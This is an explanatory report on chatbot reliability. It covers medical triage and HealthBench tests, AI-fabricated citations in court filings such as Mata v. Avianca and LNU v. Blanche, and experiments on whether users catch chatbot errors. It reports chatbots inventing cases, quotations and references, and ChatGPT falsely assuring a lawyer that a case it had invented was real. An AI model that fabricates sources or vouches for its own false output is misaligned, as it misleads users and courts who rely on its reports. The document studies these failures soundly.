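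Other recent tests leave out the human user, and their results are mixed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health tool, launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases, for example by telling patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. When the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases often changed, mostly towards less urgent care.

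Doctors wrote the descriptions, so those failures can't be explained by patients forgetting to mention something. They fit the Oxford finding that models are much better at naming a condition than at judging how quickly it needs care. However, the 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so the 52% may depend heavily on a few difficult ones. *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Pre-Travel Health Consultations* summarises a test by other researchers in which 22 ChatGPT versions tended to make the opposite error, recommending more urgent care than necessary. They gave the right advice on whether to seek care about 70% of the time.

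Chatbots seem to do better when people simply ask for information about a known disease. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A*, researchers asked GPT-5.5 and four other chatbots 20 questions each. None of the 100 answers contained harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines, although Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Kimi left out more key information than the others. A patient who asks about bladder cancer already has the diagnosis, so much less depends on how they describe their symptoms.

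### Five chatbots and 250 questions

A fifth of the answers that five chatbots gave to health questions were "highly problematic", according to the Irish Times column *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026). The figure comes from a BMJ Open study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

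Two experts on each subject rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They looked at accuracy, completeness and false balance, which means treating scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

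Tiller and colleagues asked chatbots harder questions than most people do. They chose subjects with a lot of misinformation and designed the questions to push chatbots towards bad advice. Some were ordinary, such as whether hepatitis B vaccines are effective. Others contained a dubious assumption, such as one reported in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The rate of one in five on these questions therefore doesn't mean that one in five health answers is dangerous.

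The format of the question also made a large difference. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the questions were open-ended, about 32% of the answers to them were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions, which often had a single right answer. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition.

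*Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the publisher BMJ Group, reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That figure is probably the total of Grok's somewhat and highly problematic answers. Otherwise Grok would account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers from all five chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that quality didn't differ significantly between them.

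The models were already old when the study came out in April 2026. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022, and newer models had replaced it in ChatGPT well before the test. Either the researchers used a model that was more than two years old or the version is listed wrongly. Either way, the study is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

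Some of its findings may be more outdated than others. The chatbots answered confidently and declined only two of the 250 questions, and none produced a fully accurate list of references. Invented references were still a problem in a later test about rosacea, a skin condition. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The same paper cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who used the kinds of questions patients ask and rated 22% of Claude's answers and 43% of Llama's as problematic, and 5% and 13%, respectively, as unsafe.

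### What a HealthBench score means

Developers' own tests show clear progress. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, up from 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. That is in addition to the drop of about 60% in factual errors on high-stakes prompts. The benchmark doesn't count right answers, so a score of 54.0 doesn't mean that Sol gets barely half its medical answers right.

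HealthBench is a collection of open-ended health cases developed by 262 physicians, according to *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*. Physicians write a list of criteria for each case and attach points to them, positive for things a good answer should include and negative for things it shouldn't. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total number of points, after deductions, divided by the most an answer could earn. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, and the criteria are these invented ones:

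| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | +8 |
| Asks how old the baby is | +5 |
| Lists warning signs to watch for | +4 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +3 |
| Suggests giving aspirin | −6 |

An accurate answer that gives only the advice about urgent care earns 8 of 20 points, or 40%. An answer that meets all five criteria earns 14 points, or 70%, although aspirin can be dangerous for children. A higher score usually means a better answer, but it doesn't show what share of answers are correct or safe.

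The level of the score depends heavily on which cases and criteria the test includes. OpenAI reports four versions:

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 | 44.1 |
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 | 94.8 |

Sol scores 31 on one version and almost 96 on another, so neither figure is very informative by itself. Comparisons between models on the same version are more useful, provided the answers are of similar length. Long answers have more chances to meet criteria that earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores. On HealthBench Professional it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate. Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score from 56.6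 to 54.0. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were nearly as long, so the adjustment explains almost none of the 15.6-point rise.

However, HealthBench Professional tests the kinds of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, and clinicians know which symptoms to mention. The general HealthBench is a closer match for the public, and the improvement there was much smaller. Sol scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant after the adjustment for length, but only 1.2 points higher before it. Luna, the model that free users get, gained 1.9 points after the adjustment and lost 0.2 before it. So Luna's answers were about as good as its predecessor's by the physicians' criteria, but they were shorter, which helps readers find the important sentence.

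None of these scores measures what the user does next. Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without people could have predicted their results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, choosing ones that matched the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

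They also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results on a given scenario did not predict how well people named conditions, and only weakly predicted how well people chose the level of care. The simulated patients also varied far less than real users. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test medical chatbots with real people before releasing them to the public.

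## Invented citations in court filings

Many lawyers have failed to catch a chatbot's mistakes before filing them in court. They ought to catch more than the participants in the Oxford trial did, because they know how to look up a case and have a duty to check what they file. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,184 court cases worldwide involving false AI-generated material, usually citations of decisions that don't exist. In the United States, lawyers account for about 39% of the cases and people representing themselves for about 59%.

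### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began when a metal serving cart hit Roberto Mata's knee on a flight to New York. He sued the airline, Avianca, which argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. Schwartz's firm had a research service that gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

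In his June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel quotes the prompts that the lawyer Steven Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy extended the deadline to sue, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. He did not ask in any of the quoted prompts whether the argument was right. ChatGPT produced case names, citations and excerpts, and it invented at least six of the decisions.

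Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it only for style. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of the cases, the court ordered LoDuca to produce them, and he submitted excerpts that had come from ChatGPT. One invented decision cites itself as precedent. In another, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", the claimant changes from Susan Varghese, suing over a death, to Anish Varghese, denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

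Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It answered that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. He first presented this exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, but later said he already suspected the case was fake when he asked. Either way, asking ChatGPT was a poor check because ChatGPT had supplied the citation. Schwartz had also searched for the full decision, which was a better check, and found nothing. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

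### LNU v. Blanche

Three years later, similar errors appeared in an asylum appeal in California. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a disciplinary order from a federal appeals court, describes the errors in briefs signed by the lawyer Mike Sethi. The opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real decisions that don't contain them. The reply brief cited *Singh v. Gonzales* as recognizing that minor translation errors don't make an asylum seeker's account unreliable. *Singh* is a real case, but concerned a late request to reopen proceedings.

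Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the invented cases while preparing for the hearing. The government's lawyers had not pointed them out. Sethi then told the court that the citations were typographical errors and asked to replace them with two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The judges found that the replacements didn't support the points either. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, but conceded minutes later that somebody might have.

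The judges then found five citations of nonexistent cases in Sethi's briefs for two other appeals. One was "Eduardo v. Garland" again, with the same volume and page number. Either an AI tool produced it twice or someone copied it from one brief to another. So appearing in an earlier brief doesn't make a citation any more likely to be real.

No licensed lawyer had read the cited cases. Law graduates who weren't yet licensed wrote the firm's legal arguments, and Sethi and Rounds admitted that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing the drafts. They said the firm prohibited AI and required the writers to check their citations, but they eventually accepted that a writer had probably used AI anyway. The order doesn't identify the tool.

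The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, the firm must also state in every filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI, and certify that the citations are real. The judges wrote that they might have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had admitted the AI use when they first corrected the brief.

The clients had won their appeal anyway. Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer who maintains the database, told AFP that some lawyers win despite such errors because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

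### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The June and December 2025 figures below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the October 2026 figure comes from Vaquill AI, which sells legal data.

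| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| Mid-December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew almost fifteenfold in 16 months, but the pace has been steady since December 2025. The problem may still be growing, because decisions can take months to reach the list. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a slightly later total of 2,203 for what is evidently the same database, including 1,264 cases from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, about 250 more than the database listed in mid-December 2025. More cases from 2026 will probably turn up too.

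Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 American cases, 885 of them involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of them led to no punishment, and the database records a professional sanction in only 116. The data can't show which chatbot is worst. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name a tool, and about half of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may just reflect how many people use it.

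These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Suppose people had used AI to help write one million filings and courts had caught a tenth of the bad ones. About 2,200 cases would then mean 22,000 bad filings, or 2.2%. If people had used AI for ten million filings and courts had caught half of the bad ones, the rate would be about 0.04%. For the same reason, the larger number of cases involving self-represented people doesn't show that lawyers are more careful.

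Even a complete count of bad filings would depend on how well people check citations as well as on how often chatbots make mistakes, so it wouldn't measure the accuracy of chatbots. If a lawyer deletes five invented cases before filing, the database doesn't record them.

Courts may also have become better at noticing false citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth, since people would then have found more examples from 2023 and 2024 by now. But the database relies on what judges wrote at the time. If a judge in 2024 couldn't find a cited case and ignored it, there may be no decision to add. Wider use of AI is probably the main cause of the growth, but the database can't show how much is due to better detection.

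### Which false citations are hardest to detect

An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because a search for its name finds nothing. Checking only the volume and page number isn't enough, since those may belong to a different case. The citation ChatGPT gave for "Varghese", for example, leads to *J.D. v. Azar*.

Someone has to search the text of a decision to catch a false quotation from it. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations from a single brief, most of them attributed to real decisions and one to the opposing side's brief. She writes that AI errors are now often fabricated quotations like these instead of fake cases, which are easier to recognize.

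The hardest error to detect is citing a real case that doesn't support the point. The brief in *Fletcher* said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a sanctions award, when that decision had affirmed one. Someone who checked only that the case existed and was about sanctions would have missed this. The Ninth Circuit warns that errors like these may be more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, partly because some are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning.

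Even an accurate summary of a real case may not be enough to support a legal argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should also ask whether the source has authority over the question. A dissenting judge's opinion, for instance, doesn't have the authority of the court's ruling, even if a brief quotes it accurately.

According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 listed cases (42%) involve a real authority that doesn't support the point it was cited for. The share among all bad filings is probably higher, because these errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

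AI can help check citations, but it also raises many false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and added case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, with access to legal searches, found 84% of the errors, including 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented cases. It caught only 53% of the wrong page numbers, which usually matter less. The overall scores imply that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, so in a brief with a smaller share of errors, even more of the flagged citations would probably be false alarms.

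### How often chatbots invent citations

Unlike the court database, a controlled test can give an error rate, because the researchers know how many citations the model produced. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had at some point been the default in free ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page.

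| Model | Invented citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% |
| GPT-4o, best 2024 version | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% |

If 1.23% of citations are invented and errors are independent, a filing with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one invented case. At 6.57%, the chance is about 49%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and often less famous ones, so checking them takes more work. The test didn't count real cases that failed to support the point they were cited for as errors, so the full error rates must be higher.

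GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and the requests imitated filings in which courts had already found false citations, so the 6.57% figure is a poor estimate for today's ChatGPT or for legal questions in general.

Chatbots invent academic references too. In the rosacea test, ChatGPT-5.2 did so at least 18% of the time, well above GPT-5.1's rate for court cases. But the subjects and methods differ too much to conclude that medical references are harder to get right.

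Research tools made for lawyers can also hallucinate, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. An evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which the Ninth Circuit cites, found that tools from Westlaw and Lexis hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in 2024. These rates include answers that cited real sources that didn't support them, so they aren't comparable with the 6.57%.

Asking a chatbot for supporting cases is especially risky when there may be none. Demir tested this with excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cited a case, and the model had to pick from a list what that case had decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir removed the right option, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still chose a wrong option, from 38% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the old GPT-4o-mini. They were running with little or no reasoning, so they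 might do better with more. This fits the earlier explanation that developers' tests reward guessing.

People without legal training may run into this problem more often. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests they are more likely to describe a claim vaguely or start from a popular misconception about the law, which the chatbot may then build on.

### Why lawyers didn't check

Schwartz said he hadn't thought ChatGPT could invent a case. When he couldn't find "Varghese", he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. The mistake was more understandable in early 2023 than it would be now. Elrod writes that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, if it ever was.

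Delegation explains some of the later failures better. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and Sethi left the citations to his writers. In both firms, the person who signed assumed that someone else had read the cases. This was risky before chatbots, but fabricated citations were rare. Now a chatbot can give complete, plausible citations to someone who has never looked up a case, so a well-formatted draft is no longer good evidence that its writer did the research.

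Another reason is lack of time, which lawyers blamed in several cases that Liu and colleagues cite. Reading every cited decision takes up some of the time that AI saves, so it is tempting to skip. Experiments on how people check AI answers suggest other causes, but court records mostly contain the explanations of people trying to avoid punishment. In *Fletcher*, for example, the lawyer blamed publicly available versions of the cases, and the judges didn't believe her.

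Some people may not even realize they are relying on a chatbot. In 2026 a senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case that apparently came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted by the blogger guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*

Courts can't always rely on the opposing side to catch invented citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed them. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe.

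### What courts and firms require

American courts generally allow lawyers to use AI but hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. The Ninth Circuit says the signer must read the cited authorities and make sure they are real, correctly attributed and accurately represented. The same duty applies if an assistant wrote the draft without AI.

Courts disagree about whether they need special rules for AI. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered making everyone certify either that they hadn't used AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after many public commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. By contrast, Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that citations exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed making signers vouch for them.

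An explicit rule could help people who represent themselves and don't know that chatbots invent cases, but it may do less for lawyers. LoDuca had read none of the cases in his filing when he declared under penalty of perjury that it was true, so a second declaration might not have stopped him.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill AI, says law firm managers must set clear policies on AI use. Sethi's firm said it already had such a policy, which shows that a ban achieves little if nobody checks the drafts. The firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read all the briefs its writers prepare.

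People without a lawyer can use CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions, to check whether a case exists and contains a given quotation. They may still struggle to tell whether the case supports their argument.

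## Whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong

To find out how often people notice a chatbot's mistakes, researchers show them answers already known to be right or wrong. People are bad at telling the two apart just by reading them. Many don't look anything up, and in the one experiment that tracked this, people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one.

### Judging an answer by reading it

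Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. Each person saw a right or wrong answer to one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. The mistakes were large. One wrong answer recommended watering the plant every day. Another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, making the acceleration four times too high. The third gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

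On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, someone who saw a right answer would give a higher rating than someone who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time. If people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, the figure would be 50%. In the Oxford trial, too, people were barely better than chance at picking out the chatbot's correct suggestions.

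Most participants also saw a label marking the chatbot's confidence in its answer as high or low, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low confidence 3.62, so the label influenced people about as much as the answer's accuracy did.

People did care about accuracy once they knew whether the chatbot's answer was right. Before the researchers told them, seeing a right answer rather than a wrong one raised their trust in the chatbot by only 0.08 standard deviations. Afterward, the difference was 1.94 standard deviations.

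Participants rated the medical answers slightly lower than the others, at 3.60 compared with about 3.74. But among those who saw a confidence indicator, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was not significantly larger for medicine than for the other topics. Participants seem to have been warier of medical answers in general, but no better at spotting errors such as a dangerous dose.

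The experiment probably understates how well people can spot errors when an answer matters to them. Participants only rated a screenshot and had little reason to look anything up. Someone about to take labetalol might compare the answer with the label on the box.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of earlier research, distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. People can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without finding a mistake. In one experiment cited in the review, by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims it had generated. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor way to measure how much people rely on AI answers.

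People can rely on a chatbot too much, by accepting wrong answers (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting right ones (underreliance). Suppose a city's chatbot answers 100 questions about permits, 90 of them correctly. Ana accepts every answer. Ben distrusts chatbots and rejects 30 answers at random. Cleo checks the answers that look odd to her.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 63 | 86 |
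| Right answers rejected | 0 | 27 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 30% | 4% |

Ben accepts fewer wrong answers than Ana only because he accepts fewer answers of any kind. He is no better than she is at telling right answers from wrong ones, but an experiment that showed people only wrong answers would make him look better at it.

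Calibration applies to people as well as to models. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and Ana is 90% sure of each one. She is calibrated on average, but her confidence doesn't help her tell which ten to doubt. To be useful, it would have to be lower for the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

A model's own probabilities often contain some information about whether its answer is right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) examines whether readers pick up on this information. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, the study found a systematic gap between the model's confidence and readers' confidence in its answers. For example, a model might be 60% sure of an answer but explain it so fluently that a reader is 85% sure. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's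 confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This result is compatible with Warren and colleagues' experiment. People rely on how confident a chatbot sounds, which helps them if that confidence reflects its chance of being right and misleads them otherwise.

### When people can look things up

People who see only a screenshot of a chatbot's answer have little opportunity to check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a working chatbot, a web search button and a small payment for accuracy. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions after seeing the chatbot's answer to each, which was right for three and wrong for three. They could ask the chatbot more questions or visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

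One question asked which non-primate animal was first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. The right answer was the bottlenose dolphin, which passed the test in a 2001 study. The wrong version gave the Asian elephant, which passed in a better-known 2006 study.

People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to choose the right answer when the chatbot was right, and less likely to when it was wrong. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the odds of choosing the right answer were about 1.7 times as high in the first case and about 0.7 times as high in the second. The two effects nearly cancelled out because half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

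Real chatbots are right far more often than that, so trusting them is more useful than it looks in this experiment. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, a typical participant with average trust would have got about 72% of the questions right, and one who was one standard deviation more trusting would have got about 80%. These are rough figures calculated from Yazan and colleagues' estimates.

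Cause and effect are somewhat unclear, though, because the researchers measured trust after the questions. People who caught the chatbot making mistakes may have reported lower trust as a result.

People also often rejected correct answers. When they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, they tended to reject its answer. For each standard deviation harder they judged a question to be for the chatbot, their odds of getting it right were about 2.5 times as high if the chatbot was wrong, but about a fifth as high if it was right. People who felt they knew more about a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer, perhaps because the wrong answers were popular misconceptions.

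#### Who checks, and whether it helps

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked much less. People were about equally likely to open a website whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong.

The more trusting participants were also more likely to ask the chatbot itself further questions. Steven Schwartz did the same when he asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real.

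Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate, probably because of how the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer they found in search results. Someone who searched for animals that recognise themselves in mirrors could easily land on a page about elephants. The result is weak evidence about questions that the first search result settles, such as a standard dose listed on a pharmacy's page.

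But mistakes caused by misleading search results may be typical of the ones chatbots still make. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but current ones answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write questions on which sources conflict.

People who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or the AI summary above search results, got more questions right. Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers this way, but a given participant was no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who like to consult several AI tools may just be better at this kind of task.

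The study may have overestimated overreliance because no group answered the questions without a chatbot, and some people who chose elephants might have done so anyway. It could also have underestimated overreliance, because the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some of the most trusting users.

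### Friendly and conversational chatbots

Half of the participants in that experiment used a warm version of the chatbot. Its answers contained the same facts but began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, though the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to almost 300%. For a typical participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the estimated chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rose from about 35% to 53%.

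Yazan and colleagues emphasize that a warm tone raised the odds of agreeing with the chatbot by a statistically significant amount only when its answers were wrong. But warmth raised the odds of agreeing with right answers almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9, and that result narrowly missed significance. A warm tone probably makes people agree more in general, which is harmless when the chatbot is right. It did not significantly change how often people checked.

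Few people seemed to notice the chatbot's tone. Only seven of the 199 mentioned it when they explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those seven saw it as a reason for distrust.

A larger experiment found a similar effect with health advice. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they were told was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, and it gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the more conversational assistant more credible, according to the university's account (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The researchers think conversation makes people less likely to see the chatbot as a mere machine,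 incapable of judgment.

Each participant also used one of four versions of the interface. One had no way to check the answer, one had a small warning icon, one had a button they could click to check whether evidence supported the answer, and one made them click the button before going on. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button, whether or not they had to.

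People who choose to check may already be suspicious, so if their trust is lower afterward, the check may not be the reason. Prior suspicion is a less likely explanation in the forced version, where everyone has to click.

The experiment can't show what the button would do to trust in right answers, because the assistant never gave one. Seeing that a true answer was well supported might raise people's trust in it, or the request to check might alone make them doubt it. With about 60 people in each combination of style and interface, smaller differences between the versions would also have been hard to detect.

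### Links that nobody opens

Citations can make an answer more convincing even if they have nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people read answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones.

Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, so links seem to reassure people most when they don't open them. Some of those who checked may have found that a link was irrelevant, while others may have checked because they already had doubts.

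People's trust in an AI answer also depends on the source it cites. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, commissioned by the AOP, a British association of online publishers. More than 90% trusted an answer when they completely trusted its source, compared with about 25% when they felt neutral about the source and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

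The sensible habit of preferring good sources can mislead readers when the linked source doesn't support the answer. In the EBU and BBC study, for example, Gemini linked to a Telegraph video that didn't support its answer. A reader who trusted the Telegraph and didn't click the link would have been more confident in the answer for no good reason.

### What people say about trust and checking

Use of chatbots is growing even though few people say they trust them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* surveyed people in nine countries: Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people across these countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with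 news made entirely by AI.

That 12% concerns news production rather than trust in chatbots' answers. In the institute's separate *Digital News Report*, about a fifth of people worldwide said they trusted answers from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. In the UK, 6% said they trusted chatbots' answers.

People who say they have little trust in chatbots don't necessarily doubt the answers they get. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants rated chatbots' trustworthiness at 3.4 out of 7 on average, slightly below the midpoint, but many still accepted wrong answers. Some people may distrust chatbots in general but trust a particular answer.

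In a 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they sometimes checked the answers, while 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. One of the most common methods was looking for more information online, and one of the least common was asking the chatbot how confident it was. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people also said they verified AI answers that appeared in search results, especially answers about health or politics.

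The figures for opening links are much lower. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users in the Ipsos survey said they would click on at least one link to a media site in an answer. The figure was 34% for Google searches with an AI summary and 37% for Google's conversational AI Mode.

These surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. Someone who checks one answer in fifty is checking "some of the time", but might not click on a link in a typical answer. People can also check without clicking a link, by running their own search or asking a friend. The 26% figure comes from what people say they would do, not from a count of clicks. The AOP also has an interest in drawing attention to a low figure, because its members lose visitors when people don't click.

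Records of what people do would settle the matter, but they are scarce. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 68% of participants opened at least one ordinary website while answering the six questions. People using ChatGPT at home probably check less, because the participants had a search button in front of them, were paid extra for accuracy and knew that a browser extension was recording them.

Across 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news use them to assess how reliable a news source is, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. NPR's test suggests that this can work well, but checking sources this way doesn't protect people from the chatbot's own mistakes.

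### Whether people check less as chatbots improve

A more accurate chatbot could make its users less careful. If a share *e* of answers is wrong and users catch a share *c* of those errors, they end up believing errors in

*e* × (1 − *c*)

of the answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and users catch half, they believe errors in 5%. If 4% are wrong and users catch only one in ten, they believe errors in 3.6%. Users have become much worse at catching errors, but they are still better off.

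In this example, users would be better off with the more accurate chatbot even if they caught none of its errors, since they would believe errors in 4% of answers instead of 5%. A smaller improvement could leave them worse off. If the error rate fell only to 6% and users caught one in ten errors, they would believe errors in 5.4% of answers.

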